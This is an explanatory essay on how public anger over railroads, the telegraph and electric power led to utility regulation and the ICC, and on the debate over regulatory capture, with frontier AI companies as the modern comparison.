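# Public anger and lasting regulation: what railroads, telegraphs and electricity suggest for frontier AI companies

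## Railroads, telegraphs, power companies and the question they raise about AI

Between the 1860s and the 1930s, Americans who relied on railroads, the telegraph and electric power turned against the companies that supplied them and pressed for laws to bring those companies under public control. This was a populist backlash, meaning broad public anger at a dominant industry's power, organised enough to demand legislation. Historians and economists still disagree about whether the resulting regulation worked for the public over the long run. Their disagreement matters in 2026 because people now discuss frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models and sell access to them, in the same terms as those older industries. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has said he sees "a future where intelligence is a utility like electricity or water". The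 law professor Ganesh Sitaraman quotes him in *AI as a Public Utility* (2026) and finds the same idea in the socialist magazine *Jacobin* and in a Reuters commentary. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to create a new expert agency. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, fears that the AI companies will write the rules themselves. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), objects that every major technological revolution brings calls for political control and that Americans should refuse this one. All of them are guessing at what would happen if such calls succeeded, whereas the outcome for railroads, telegraphs and electricity is on record.

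### Three industries and their laws

By the late 1860s, farmers in Illinois or Iowa selling grain in eastern cities had to ship it by rail, often with only one railroad to choose from, and then pass it through a grain elevator, a tall warehouse that moves grain between railcars and ships. They resented the charges, and they resented that a railroad would carry one customer's goods for less than another's. Four midwestern states responded with price caps and other controls called the Granger laws, named after the farmers' association behind them. In 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not regulate the price of a journey that crossed its borders, which left much of the traffic unregulated. The following year Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act and created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to enforce it. Congress did not clearly give the ICC power to fix maximum rates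 until the Hepburn Act of 1906, and it voted to abolish the commission in 1995.

Western Union bought its two largest telegraph rivals in 1866. After that, merchants, newspapers and grain traders who needed same-day news had only one company to buy it from in most places. Critics attacked its prices and its close tie to the Associated Press, which supplied newspapers with out-of-town news. They grew more alarmed in 1881, when the financier Jay Gould took control of Western Union. Reformers wanted the Post Office to run its own telegraph, but Congress considered many bills and never created one. Sitaraman counts the telegraph among the industries that utility principles once governed, though Congress did not put interstate telegraph companies under the ICC until 1910, 44 years after Western Union bought its rivals. It moved them to the new Federal Communications Commission in 1934.

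Electric companies started in the 1880s as local businesses that needed a franchise, a contract with the city allowing them to run wires along its streets. Streetcar lines and factories came to depend on them, and later most households did too. People complained about prices and about the deals by which companies won their franchises, and many cities built their own plants. In 1907 New York and Wisconsin gave state commissions power over electric companies, and other states soon did the same. Samuel Insull, a utility magnate who had learned the business under Thomas Edison, supported state regulation because he saw it as the way to prevent city ownership. In 1910 he wrote that "the obligations of monopoly must be accepted" (Phenomenal World, 2026). The Great Depression brought a second round of anger. Holding companies, which own shares in other companies, had gained control of local utilities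 through structures that escaped state regulators and shifted risk onto small investors. The biggest went bankrupt, and Insull fled to Europe facing charges of larceny and embezzlement, of which juries later acquitted him. In 1935 Congress passed a law against the holding companies and put interstate sales of electricity under federal control.

### What made a business a public utility

A public utility is a privately or publicly owned business that others depend on and that the law subjects to special duties, such as serving all comers at reasonable prices. American law never had a fixed list of public utilities. It relied instead on the phrase "affected with a public interest," which gained its legal force from a dispute over grain storage.

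In 1871 the Illinois legislature capped the price of storing grain in Chicago's elevators at two cents a bushel for the first thirty days. Munn & Scott, which had built its elevator nine years earlier, refused to take out the licence the law required and kept charging two cents for only twenty days. A Chicago court fined the firm $100. The firm argued that the law took its property without due process, in violation of the Fourteenth Amendment. In March 1877 the Supreme Court ruled for the state, seven to two, in *Munn v. Illinois*.

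Chief Justice Morrison Waite built his opinion on the work of Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge. Hale had written that the owner of a wharf may charge whatever his customers will agree to, unless his is the only wharf in the port. In that case the wharf is no longer purely private but "affected with a public interest", and the owner must keep his charges reasonable. In 1810 English judges extended the rule to a London company that alone could store wine before the importer had paid duty on it, and one of them held that a "virtual monopoly" was enough. Waite thought the rule also fitted Chicago's grain elevators, which their own lawyer had placed in the "gateway of commerce". The grain of seven or eight western states passed through fourteen elevators on its way to the Atlantic coast. Nine firms controlled all fourteen, and every January the owners published in the newspapers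 the prices they had agreed among themselves.

Waite also rejected some objections that any new industry might raise. It made no difference that the business was young or that no earlier statute was quite like this one. Nor did it matter that Munn & Scott had invested before the law was passed, since anyone entering such a trade took the risk of regulation along with the profits. If legislators abused the power to regulate, he wrote, "the people must resort to the polls, not to the courts". But by the 1890s judges were striking down rates they considered too low.

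Justice Stephen Field, in dissent, thought the rule had no limit. He argued that the public has an interest in houses, cloth and books, so Waite's reasoning would let a legislature fix rents. Field read Hale as speaking only of property that the owner had dedicated to public use, usually in return for some special privilege. In his view, calling a tailor or a horseshoeing blacksmith public did not make them so. The blacksmith was a weak example, because Sitaraman lists horseshoeing blacksmiths among the trades that once came under public utility principles. Field's main objection is stronger. Waite's wording covers any property whose use is "of public consequence", which is nearly everything, but the facts he relied on were about monopoly. Justice Joseph Bradley, who had voted with Waite, tied the doctrine directly to monopoly soon afterwards, according to the legal reference entry *Affected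 With a Public Interest*.

The Supreme Court reaffirmed *Munn* in 1892, upholding a New York cap of five-eighths of a cent a bushel on handling grain. But the justices never said exactly which businesses it covered, and in 1934, in a case about the price of milk (*Nebbia v. New York*), they held that there was no closed class. Since then the choice has largely been up to legislators. Sitaraman describes the historical test as a matter of family resemblance. Utilities tend to sell a service that people need in order to do something else, and competition among them tends to work badly. Sometimes the industry is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could. In other cases, each new user makes the service more valuable to the rest, or customers cannot easily switch.

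### The usual tools

Most of the tools that legislators have used on utilities were already in use in the Chicago grain trade of the 1870s. Sitaraman and Narechania (2023) point out in *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that these tools set the terms of a market in advance, whereas antitrust law applies only after a company has done harm and someone sues.

- Price control, or rate regulation. The two-cent cap is the crude version. Regulators of electricity more often do what American Affairs calls "one big division problem": they add up the company's costs, including a reasonable return on what it has invested, and divide by the amount of electricity it sells. A company with costs of $10 million a year and sales of 100 million kilowatt-hours may charge ten cents for each.
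- Equal treatment. Illinois law made each Chicago elevator publish its rates every January and apply them to grain "from any person or source". A business that must carry anyone's goods or messages on equal terms is a common carrier.
- Duty to serve. Hale's ferryman had to turn up at the proper times with a boat in good order. A power company must connect the farmhouse at the end of the road as well as the apartment block, and it usually spreads the extra cost over all its customers.
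- Licences to enter. Nobody could run a large Chicago elevator without a licence from the county court and a $10,000 bond, and the court could revoke the licence of an owner who broke the law.
- Separation of business lines. Railroads brought the grain to Chicago but did not own the elevators, and the owners' lawyer told the Court that public policy forbade it. A railroad with an elevator of its own would have had every reason to deliver late to the others.
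- Public ownership. A city builds and runs its own power plant. In a milder form, government competes with private firms, as the Postal Service does in parcels, and Sitaraman and Narechania call this a public option.

These rules make different demands on a regulator. Separation is easy to police, since a company either owns an elevator or does not. Equal treatment requires watching how a company treats each customer. Price control is harder still. The legal scholar Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, doubted that it could be done at all, because an agency has to know the company's real costs and he thought the instruments for measuring them did not exist. Regulators have set electricity prices this way for about a century, so his claim is too strong, but a company does know its own costs better than anyone checking them. Sitaraman and Narechania defend licences partly by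 pointing to the railroads, which overbuilt at great expense, fought price wars and ended in bankruptcy or merger. But a rule that prevents wasteful building also keeps out rivals, and the companies already in the market know this.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator consistently serves the industry it oversees, against the public purpose it was given. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss (2014) also require that the industry intended this result and acted to bring it about. They concede that perhaps no case meets their definition without controversy. In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book, Wallach stresses the reason, which is that someone first has to say what the public interest was.

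One case from the book shows why that standard is useful. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, officials at the federal agency that oversaw offshore drilling took gifts and, in some cases, bribes from the companies they inspected. Christopher Carrigan, who wrote the chapter on the agency, found that its eagerness to open more of the Gulf of Mexico to drilling had broad public support and followed instructions from politicians, even though the officials' misconduct made the agency look like a textbook example of capture.

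An industry can capture an agency at two points, and each leaves different evidence. It may shape the law that creates the agency, so that the regulator serves the companies from its first day just by following the statute. The economist George Stigler made this version famous in 1971, when he wrote that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry", though he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in that article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. A historian looking for this kind of capture reads the statute and asks who drafted it and who lobbied for it. Alternatively, legislators may create an honest agency that drifts towards the industry as it ages, and then the evidence is in decades of rulings. Carpenter calls the first kind "statutory" capture and the second "agency" capture, according to the review *Regulatory Capture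 Recaptured*.

Posner offered a reason why an agency's age might matter. Legislators watch a new agency closely because they have just been fighting over the problem it is meant to solve, but they stop watching when other problems arise. He was not convinced that this happens in practice. He argued that an industry strong enough to take over an agency should have been strong enough to prevent its creation. The ICC also seemed to him to have moved in the opposite direction, since the later railroad laws were harder on the railroads than the first.

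The best-known evidence that regulators move closer to industry as they age is a letter Richard Olney wrote in 1892. Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. He wrote that the Interstate Commerce Commission satisfied the popular demand for control, though the courts had left its supervision "almost entirely nominal", and that the older such a commission got, the more it would see things the railroads' way. Generations of scholars have quoted the letter as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss answer that Olney was making a prediction, and that the letter cannot show whether it came true.

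### Survival, power and purpose

Olney advised keeping the ICC because it was weak, so durable oversight has to mean more than an agency's survival. Three separate tests help in judging each case.

Survival is the simplest to check, because the statute book shows whether the agency, or a successor with its duties, still exists decades later. An agency has real power if it can make a company do something expensive that it would rather not do, and the courts will back the order. The evidence for this is what happened when companies resisted. An agency has kept its purpose if its decisions still work against the abuse that first angered people. Deciding this takes judgement, and historians who agree on all the facts can still differ. They have to compare the agency's decisions with the original grievance rather than with its statute, because an agency captured by the industry from the start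 may follow its statute to the letter.

Suppose that in 1900 two firms own all the cranes in a port. Merchants angry about the firms' fees persuade the state legislature to set up a Crane Commission to keep the fees reasonable. Five years later the state's highest court rules that the commission can recommend a fee but cannot order one, and the two firms leave their fees unchanged. In 1920 the legislature lets the commission license new crane firms. By 1950 the commission has forty employees and its own building, and it has rejected every applicant on the ground that more competition would weaken the existing firms.

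The Crane Commission easily passes the test of survival. It fails the test of power because it has never lowered a fee, and its real power to license restricts would-be rivals but not the two firms. It also fails the test of purpose, because the merchants wanted cheaper cranes and the commission now protects the people who overcharge them.

The facts so far do not settle whether the commission was also captured. It probably was if the two firms lobbied for the licensing law and supplied the arguments for each rejection. If legislators instead gave the commission that job because dockworkers feared that new operators would cut wages, then it lost its purpose through ordinary politics, and an inquiry into the firms' influence would find very little.

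## The view that public protest built lasting regulation

Some scholars credit farmers with shaping most of American regulation. They argue that the railroads fought public control at every stage, and that organised voters kept pressing their legislatures until they won it.

### The farm vote

Elizabeth Sanders's *Roots of Reform* (1999) argues that farmers' movements did more than any other political force to build up the federal government in the fifty years before the First World War. Sanders, a political scientist, was answering historians, above all Gabriel Kolko, who held that big business had shaped the regulation of the Progressive Era (about 1900 to 1917). Those historians relied on businessmen's letters and trade association archives. Sanders objects that such records are so abundant that anyone can find a capitalist in them who favoured some federal programme. In the early 1900s,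 for example, business opinion favoured a new national bank, but not the one Congress created in 1913. She looked instead at how members of Congress voted on actual bills.

A critical review from the Independent Institute describes her method. She divided the country into 34 trading areas, each centred on a city with a Federal Reserve bank or branch. Areas where manufacturing added more than $300 of value per inhabitant were the "core", those under $200 were the "periphery", and the rest were "diverse". She assigned every congressional district and state to an area and compared how their members voted on nearly sixty Progressive Era measures. These included a wider jurisdiction for the ICC, the income tax and the Federal Reserve Act, according to the Social History Portal's review of *Roots of Reform*. Members from the mainly agricultural periphery voted heavily for the bills, and core Republicans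 opposed them. The farm members won when progressive Republicans from diverse areas joined them, along with a few core Democrats close to labour unions.

Industrial workers had grievances too, but they won less from Congress. Sanders explains this largely by geography. Members of Congress represent districts and states, and farmers dominated whole ones. Many workers lived in northern cities whose prosperity depended on the industries they were fighting. After 1896 the Democratic Party carried on the legacy of the People's Party, the farmers' party of the 1890s, and the Democrats' opponents could present their programme as a threat to the northern economy.

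The Independent Institute's reviewer notes that Sanders ran no formal statistical tests, and that on some bills the gap between regions was small enough to be due to chance. On others, support in the periphery was several times that in the core, so the overall pattern probably holds. The evidence is weaker for the early laws because the manufacturing figures she used to classify regions do not exist for the nineteenth century. The reviewer also thinks that farmers often blamed monopolies for troubles with other causes, such as interest rates that reflected the risk of lending to farms. That may be right, but farmers could have been wrong about the causes and still supplied the votes for regulation.

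Sanders herself, however, says that farmers wanted Congress to write clear rules into statutes and distrusted officials with discretion. The Breakthrough Institute's *Raiding Progress* argues that they took this position because college-educated northeasterners would have filled the posts in any powerful agency, whereas farmers could elect their own members of the House. But the alliance of farmers and workers was too weak to control the whole process, and presidents, core Republicans and some progressives steered reform towards agencies. Farm votes therefore explain Congress's decision to act better than its choice to act through commissions.

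### Rate control as industrial policy

The votes also don't show what farmers hoped to gain. They presumably wanted cheaper shipping for grain. The historian Noam Maggor argues in *Escaping the Periphery* (2024) that they also wanted factories nearby. He treats railroad rate regulation as an industrial policy, a deliberate government effort to steer which industries grow and where.

His argument starts with how railroads set prices. Railroads had large fixed costs. Several lines competed between big cities, so they cut their long-distance rates sharply. A country station often had only one line, which could charge enough to cover the fixed costs of the whole railroad. S. J. Loughran, a machinist and newspaperman from Des Moines, described the result to a Senate committee in 1886, saying that eastern manufacturers could send goods to almost any point in Iowa for less than an Iowa firm paid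 to ship between two places in the state.

An Illinois law of 1871 required a railroad to charge less for a short trip than for a longer one over the same road, and other states passed versions of it. Their commissioners did not need to control traffic that crossed state lines, because if they lowered local rates, the railroad would have to try to recover the money on its long hauls. Alpheus Stickney, a Minnesota railroad man, defended this because he thought rates on competitive routes were too low and other rates too high. Arthur Hadley, a Yale economist and the leading authority on railroads, thought it would backfire. He argued that a railroad needed both high local rates and the heavy through traffic that only low rates attracted, and that equal charges would cut the profits that paid for service to small places.

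Several of the 1886 witnesses saw the matter as Maggor does. J. M. Joseph, an Iowa farmer, told the senators that the state's railroads carried more coal than grain, and that high local charges on coal and timber did more harm than the price of shipping grain. William Dean, a trader from Saint Paul, thought that higher rates to the coast might be worthwhile if they brought industry "nearer to the grain-fields". Jabez Burrows, a Nebraska farmer, wanted factory workers close by who would buy what farmers grew. These few witnesses, out of dozens at the hearings, show that the idea was circulating in the West, but not that most farmers voted for rate laws because of it.

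Maggor's main evidence that the policy worked is a comparison with Mexico. Investors from New York and Boston financed the main Mexican lines, much as eastern capital had financed railroads in the American West, and Mexican producers also complained that long hauls were cheap and short ones expensive. But President Porfirio Díaz's government faced little pressure from ordinary voters. In 1885 its development ministry accepted the railroads' reasoning and reserved its rate cuts for long trips and full carloads. The rate gap widened most beyond 1,971 kilometres, the distance from Mexico City to the border at El Paso. Between 1892 and 1898 the Mexican Central's domestic tonnage rose by 8 percent and its revenue from that traffic by 98 percent, while international tonnage rose by 180 percent and revenue by 55 percent. Revenue per ton therefore rose by more than four-fifths on domestic goods and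 fell by almost half on international ones.

In the American Midwest, by contrast, manufacturing jobs grew from about 125,000 in 1860 to 1.1 million in 1900 and 2.2 million in 1920, and the region's share of the national total rose from 11 to 25 percent. The growth was spread across several cities, whereas a single giant city dominated many exporting countries. In 1880 Chicago had less than 24 percent of the manufacturing jobs in the region's twenty leading industrial cities.

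The comparison is suggestive, but it cannot isolate the effect of rate laws. The Midwest also had millions of farmers with money to buy ploughs, and a national tariff kept out European goods. Maggor does not test whether industry grew faster in states with strict rate laws than in states with weak ones. The timing is also a problem. He notes that manufacturing jobs grew faster in the mid-sized cities than in the eight largest between 1860 and 1880, but Illinois did not set up its railroad commission until 1871, and Wisconsin and Iowa repealed their first rate laws in 1876 and 1878. The geographer David Meyer's simpler explanation is that midwestern firms had time to establish themselves before cheap transport exposed them to eastern rivals. Maggor replies that cheap transport wiped out local industry in many other parts of the world.

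His best evidence that freight charges could protect local producers comes from before the railroads. In 1841 Ohio raised the canal charge on New York salt to between two and four times the charge on Ohio salt. Shipments of outside salt through Cleveland fell from 109,000 barrels to 36,000 by 1847. But Ohio could set the tolls itself because it owned the canals, whereas railroad owners could refuse to comply and sue.

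### Commissions designed against business influence

Sanders and Maggor explain where the pressure for regulation came from, and the legal historian William Novak disputes the claim that companies then took over the commissions. In *Law and the Social Control of American Capitalism* (2010) he calls that claim a curious example of what happens "when New Left historians and New Right economists agree". Both groups treated the reformers as naive. The economists, Stigler among them, thought industries obtained regulation for their own benefit, and the historians thought businessmen had used well-meaning reformers to stabilise capitalism and hold off socialism.

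Novak (2014), in *A Revisionist History of Regulatory Capture*, answers that only the word "capture" was new. Americans had worried since the founding of the republic that private interests would corrupt public bodies, and the reformers who set up commissions shared that worry. Carpenter and Moss, who edited the book containing the essay, summarise Novak as arguing that administrative agencies were largely an attempt to prevent undue influence in legislatures, or at least to get round it. The Interstate Commerce Act fits this reading, since it barred anyone who worked for a railroad or owned its stock or bonds from serving as a commissioner, and let no political party hold more than three of the five seats.

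Novak also disputes what counts as evidence of capture. In *American Antimonopoly and the Rise of Regulated Industries Law* (2023), he stresses that reformers feared monopoly for political as well as economic reasons. Senator John Sherman told Congress in 1890 that a people who would not endure a king should not endure one over "the production, transportation, and sale" of necessities. Not all reformers wanted more competition. The economist Henry Carter Adams, who compiled the ICC's statistics, thought the choice was between an unaccountable monopoly and one established by law and managed for the public. If that was the aim, a commission that limited competition may have been doing what its founders intended.

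This is a useful warning against reading capture into every ruling that pleased a company. But people can foresee capture and still fail to prevent it. A ban on owning railroad bonds stops a commissioner from profiting directly, though he may still depend on the railroads for most of what he knows about their costs. Wallach also points out that the public gained from cheaper service when officials loosened the old controls on airlines, trucking and long-distance calls, which is hard to explain if those controls were still serving the public.

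Novak's and Sanders's accounts are also harder to reconcile than they first appear. The reformers Novak describes wanted commissions because they distrusted legislatures, while the farmers Sanders describes trusted legislatures and feared commissions.

### From grievance to commission

Together these accounts yield a sequence that a reader can check against any industry.

In this account, protest begins with a grievance that many kinds of people share. High local rates hurt a grain farmer, a coal buyer and a small manufacturer in the same town, and none of them could avoid the rates by switching railroads. People then organised, first in local associations such as the Grange and later in the Farmers' Alliances and the People's Party. Because they lived close together, they could win seats in a state legislature before they had any influence in Washington.

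The Illinois railroad commissioners of 1871 could inspect companies' books, compel witnesses to appear and issue a schedule of reasonable rates, and the attorney general had to bring the cases they started. Alexander Mitchell, who ran a large railroad in Wisconsin, wrote to the governor that his company would disregard the state's rate law. By 1887, 25 of the 38 states had railroad commissions.

The companies went to court. They lost in *Munn* but won in 1886, when the Supreme Court ruled that states could not regulate journeys across state lines. On this view, the ruling moved the protest to Congress. Voters who had won regulation in their own states now had representatives in Washington and could cite state commissions as examples, and the Senate committee of 1886 praised the states for making railroads "recognize their public obligations". The Interstate Commerce Act followed in 1887 and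 banned charging more for a short haul than for a long one "under substantially similar circumstances and conditions".

In 1897 another Supreme Court ruling badly weakened that ban, and Congress again responded with legislation. It strengthened the ICC in 1903 and 1906 and restored the rule on short hauls in 1910. By then the People's Party had collapsed. Sanders argues that its voters had moved to the Democratic Party, but Republicans controlled Congress in both 1906 and 1910, so members from farm districts needed their allies even more.

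### What could prove it wrong

This view can be tested in several ways. If it is right, the strongest support for tough bills should come from the regions with the grievance. If members of Congress from the railroads' financial centres turned out to have supplied the decisive votes in 1886–87, Sanders's account would not explain the founding law. Companies should also resist openly, as Mitchell did, and not just complain while their lawyers help to write the bill. If the people an industry angers are scattered or have little political organisation, regulation should be weak however angry they are. Finally, the thing people complained about should change. For the railroads, this means local rates should fall relative to long-distance ones.

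That last prediction raises the most serious objection, that a law can pass without controlling the industry it covers. Richard Olney advised the railroads to keep the ICC because it satisfied the public while doing little. For thirteen years after 1897, the short-haul rule remained law, but the commission could hardly enforce it.

Maggor replies by looking at what regulation cost the companies. States made railroads fence their tracks, build extra stations and keep trains running to small towns at a loss. As late as 1971 Posner, who was critical of the practice, described regulators forcing companies to fund unprofitable services with profits from other services, which he called "taxation by regulation".

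Maggor also looks at what happened after Congress made it easier in 1958 for railroads to drop passenger trains that lost money. Hundreds of towns and cities lost their service. The old rules had kept railroads running trains they wanted to stop, though the change in law does not explain all of the losses, because cars and highways were also taking passengers. This is good evidence that regulators had real power by the middle of the twentieth century, but not that they had it in the 1890s.

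Maggor does not think the power was permanent either. In *Developmental Tracks* (Phenomenal World, 2025), a shorter version of his argument, he writes that the policies rested on political alignments that people had to defend against fierce opposition, and that those alignments wore away after the Second World War.

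## The view that regulation came to serve the regulated companies

Maggor thinks the public lost control of railroad regulation after the Second World War. Other scholars date the loss much earlier, and a few say the public never had control. They disagree with one another almost as much as they disagree with Sanders and Novak.

### Olney's advice to a railroad president

In 1892 Richard Olney wrote to Charles Perkins, president of the Chicago, Burlington & Quincy Railroad, who wanted to get rid of the five-year-old ICC. Olney told him that the commission satisfied the public and could also become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people" that would protect the companies from hasty laws. Justice William Douglas quoted the letter in his 1972 dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Sierra Club v. Morton*, but he dated it 1894, which makes it look like the forecast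 of a serving attorney general. Olney was still a private lawyer reassuring a client when he wrote it, and he had good reason to make the law sound harmless.

A weak agency could shield the railroads in this way even if its commissioners were impartial. Olney also predicted that the commissioners would come to share the railroads' outlook, but he did not explain why. The letter counts against the view that the railroads wanted the commission all along, since Olney had to talk Perkins out of trying to abolish it.

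### Commissions that outlive their supporters

The political scientist Samuel Huntington (1952), in *The Marasmus of the ICC* ("marasmus" means wasting away), gave a reason why Olney's forecast might come true. He argued that an agency loses its budget and powers unless it has more political supporters than opponents. Until the First World War, the ICC's supporters were the farmers and merchants who had campaigned for it, and its opponents were the railroads and the courts.

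The ICC then lost those supporters, partly because by the time of the war it had ended the worst price discrimination, so merchants had less reason to follow its work. Farmers had less political influence as the cities grew, and Presidents Harding and Coolidge had little interest in restraining business. The railroads had decided to accept regulation. In 1920 Congress told the ICC to set rates that would give the industry as a whole a fair return on its capital. The commission needed the companies' cooperation to carry out its growing list of tasks, and it came to rely on them for political support as well.

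Huntington's evidence includes a Senate vote from 1950, when the president proposed giving the chairmen of six regulatory commissions more control over their agencies. Railroad witnesses dominated the hearings, and the Senate rejected the plan for the ICC by 66 votes to 13. Motions to block near-identical plans for the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Power Commission failed. Huntington credits the railroads with saving the ICC, but the Senate also blocked the plan for the Federal Communications Commission, which the railroads were not defending.

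His evidence about trucks is better. In 1932 the ICC reported that almost nobody was asking for regulation of truck charges to protect customers. The demand came mainly from the railroads, which wanted minimum prices for their new competitors. The commission still endorsed regulation, and railroad representatives helped draft the bill that Congress passed in 1935. All the main farm organisations and most industrial shippers opposed it. Farmers, who had fought for the ICC to get cheaper transport, lobbied against the bill for the same reason.

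Charles Morgan, a research analyst at the ICC, challenged this account in a 1953 exchange with Huntington, *The ICC Re-Examined*. He listed decisions that the railroads had fought. For example, the commission had refused to let them offer discounts for whole trainloads, and they thought it gave out trucking licences too freely. C. Dickerman Williams, a former Commerce Department lawyer, added that the ICC was then opposing a bill to speed up rate increases that the railroads wanted. Huntington replied that these were exceptions. He also said that he was describing whom the commission's policy helped, without judging whether it was good policy, and that no scandal had ever touched its decisions in individual cases. Morgan's list shows that the railroads did not control the commission, but it does not explain why the ICC asked for power over trucks when customers did not want it.

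In 1955 Marver Bernstein, another political scientist, proposed in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* that independent commissions in general go through a life cycle of gestation, youth, maturity and old age. These commissions are regulatory bodies whose members serve fixed terms and are meant to be safe from dismissal over policy. In Bernstein's account, a long public campaign produces a law, and the young commission is eager but inexperienced. By maturity the public has lost interest, and the commission prefers settled procedure to conflict. In old age it mainly protects the companies already in the business.

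Posner (2014), in *The Concept of Regulatory Capture*, objects that the comparison with a human life is misleading. People age without being attacked, whereas the agencies Bernstein described declined under pressure from companies. If age itself caused the decline, Congress could replace each commission after twenty years. But if agencies decline because only the companies still take part in their proceedings, a new commission will soon decline too.

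### Kolko's railroads

Gabriel Kolko, the historian Sanders was answering, went further and argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that railroad leaders were the main advocates of federal regulation between 1877 and 1916. If he was right, the railroads did not have to win over the ICC later.

His explanation starts with competition. Where several railroads ran between the same big cities, they formed pools, agreements to share traffic or revenue so that nobody gained by cutting prices. Members cheated by giving secret discounts, and most courts refused to enforce the agreements. In 1885 Albert Fink, who ran the leading pool, asked Congress to make the courts enforce them. The Interstate Commerce Act did require railroads to publish their rates and keep to them. Farmers could welcome this rule as fair treatment, and railroads because published prices made it easier to catch rivals cheating.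 Charles Adams, president of the Union Pacific, told a friendly congressman that he wanted a law "having a good sound, but quite harmless".

But the same act banned pooling, which Fink had asked Congress to protect. William Burt, a former railroad executive, writes in *The Political Capitalism of Gabriel Kolko* (2015) that Kolko never explained why railroads that were supposedly in control "got the stick but not the carrot". He also reports that two other critics, Bradley and Donway, faulted Kolko for taking at face value what railroad men said under threat of legislation. Adams's remark fits Olney's advice better than it fits Kolko's thesis, since someone who asks for a harmless law is trying to head off regulation.

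### Why ten companies can beat fifty million customers

George Stigler offered a general explanation in 1971. He and Claire Friedland had earlier found no evidence that regulation lowered electricity prices, and according to ProMarket (2022) that result prompted the theory. Stigler started from the fact that the state, unlike a company, can force people to do things. An industry may want to use this power to obtain a subsidy, keep out new firms, hold back a competing product or fix prices. He thought companies usually prefer barriers against new firms to subsidies, because any newcomer can claim a share of a subsidy. Gary Becker, a fellow Chicago economist writing alongside Posner (2011) in *Capture Theory and the Financial Crisis*, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new interstate airlines between 1940 and 1978.

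An example with invented numbers shows why an industry might get its way even when the public loses more than the companies gain. Suppose ten companies serve 50 million customers, and a bill would shut out new competitors and let the ten raise their prices. The companies would gain $10 million a year each, or $100 million in all, while the customers would lose $2.40 a year each, or $120 million in all. The country would be $20 million a year worse off, partly because some people would give up a service they could no longer afford.

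Now suppose the companies must spend $5 million a year on lobbyists and campaign contributions to win the law and keep it. If all ten split the cost, each pays $500,000 for a return of $10 million. Even if the other nine refused to pay, one company could cover the whole cost and come out $5 million ahead.

The customers could match that budget with ten cents each, but somebody would have to find them, explain the bill and collect the money. If this costs $3 a customer each year, it costs more than the $2.40 each would save. A customer who ignores the appeal also gets the lower price if the others succeed, which economists call free riding. Most customers will therefore never hear of the bill, and looking for it would not be worth their effort.

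A group's size matters less than the difficulty of organising its members. Posner pointed out in 1974 that an industry with 10,000 members can raise as much by collecting a dollar from each as an industry with ten members can by collecting $1,000 from each. The basic idea goes back at least to 1885, when Simon Newcomb, an astronomer and economist quoted by Becker, calculated that one cent a year from each inhabitant would yield $500,000. Newcomb wrote that those who received the money could spend part of it to make public opinion seem unanimous on their side.

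### What a movement changes

Suppose next that 5 million of the customers already belong to a farmers' association. They pay dues and go to its meetings for other reasons, such as buying supplies together and seeing their neighbours. Telling them about the bill costs only five cents a member, or $250,000 a year. Together they stand to lose $12 million, and raising dues by twenty cents a member would bring in $1 million.

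That is a fifth of what the companies spend, but the members also have votes. If they live close together in farm districts, they can unseat the legislators who support the bill. The other 45 million customers save $108 million without doing anything. If the association later breaks up, it again costs $3 to reach each customer, while the companies still stand to gain $10 million apiece and can bring the bill back.

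Read this way, Stigler's theory is consistent with Sanders's account of the farmers. They won while they were organised, and the theory predicts that they would lose ground once they were not. According to Carrigan and Coglianese, Stigler thought that blaming the ICC for serving the railroads made as much sense as blaming a grocery chain for selling groceries, and that anyone who wanted a different commission had to change the political support behind it.

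Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, turned the theory into a formal model in 1976 and gave customers a larger role. His regulator wants as much political support as possible from all sides, so he does not give the industry everything it wants. In the example, raising the overcharge from $2.30 to $2.40 would anger customers about as much as the first ten cents did, but it would add little to profits because at high prices the companies are already losing sales. The regulator might therefore stop at $1.50.

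The same reasoning implies that regulation will make a monopoly charge less than it would like and let companies that used to compete charge more than the market allowed. Railroad rates followed this pattern after 1887. According to *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* (Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast, 1987), short-haul rates fell from near monopoly levels, and long-haul rates, which competition had kept down, rose.

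The direct tests of Stigler's own version are less impressive. He studied state limits on truck weight in the 1930s and found that they were looser where farmers relied heavily on trucks and tighter where railroad journeys were short, presumably because trucks took more business from railroads on short trips. Daniel Carpenter suggests that safety could explain the railroad result instead, since thinly populated states have longer railroad journeys and fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger. Stigler also studied the licensing of workers such as dentists and embalmers, and admitted that those results were "not robust". By 1974 Posner knew of only three studies that tested the economic theory itself, and thought only the one on trucks clearly supported it.

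Congress soon also acted in ways that the theory had trouble explaining. It passed consumer and environmental laws that industries had opposed, and in the late 1970s and early 1980s it removed many of the controls that had kept new airlines and truckers out. Peltzman later extended the theory to explain deregulation, which Stigler had not predicted.

### Evidence that would count against each claim

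Kolko, and often Stigler, described what Carpenter calls statutory capture, while Huntington and Bernstein described agency capture.

The claim that an industry obtained a law is weaker if the law omits what the companies most wanted, or if their shares fall when it passes. Companies' speeches in favour of the bill are poor evidence for the claim, because companies that expect to be regulated anyway will praise a mild bill to avoid a harsher one. Private letters written before any bill looked likely to pass would be better evidence.

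The claim that an industry won over an existing agency implies that the agency changed. It fails if the agency kept ruling against the companies on matters that cost them a lot of money, or if it never had a public purpose to abandon. Kolko and Huntington therefore cannot both be right about the early ICC, because if the railroads were behind the commission from 1887, they did not need to win it over in the 1920s. Perkins's wish to abolish the commission fits Huntington's account better than Kolko's.

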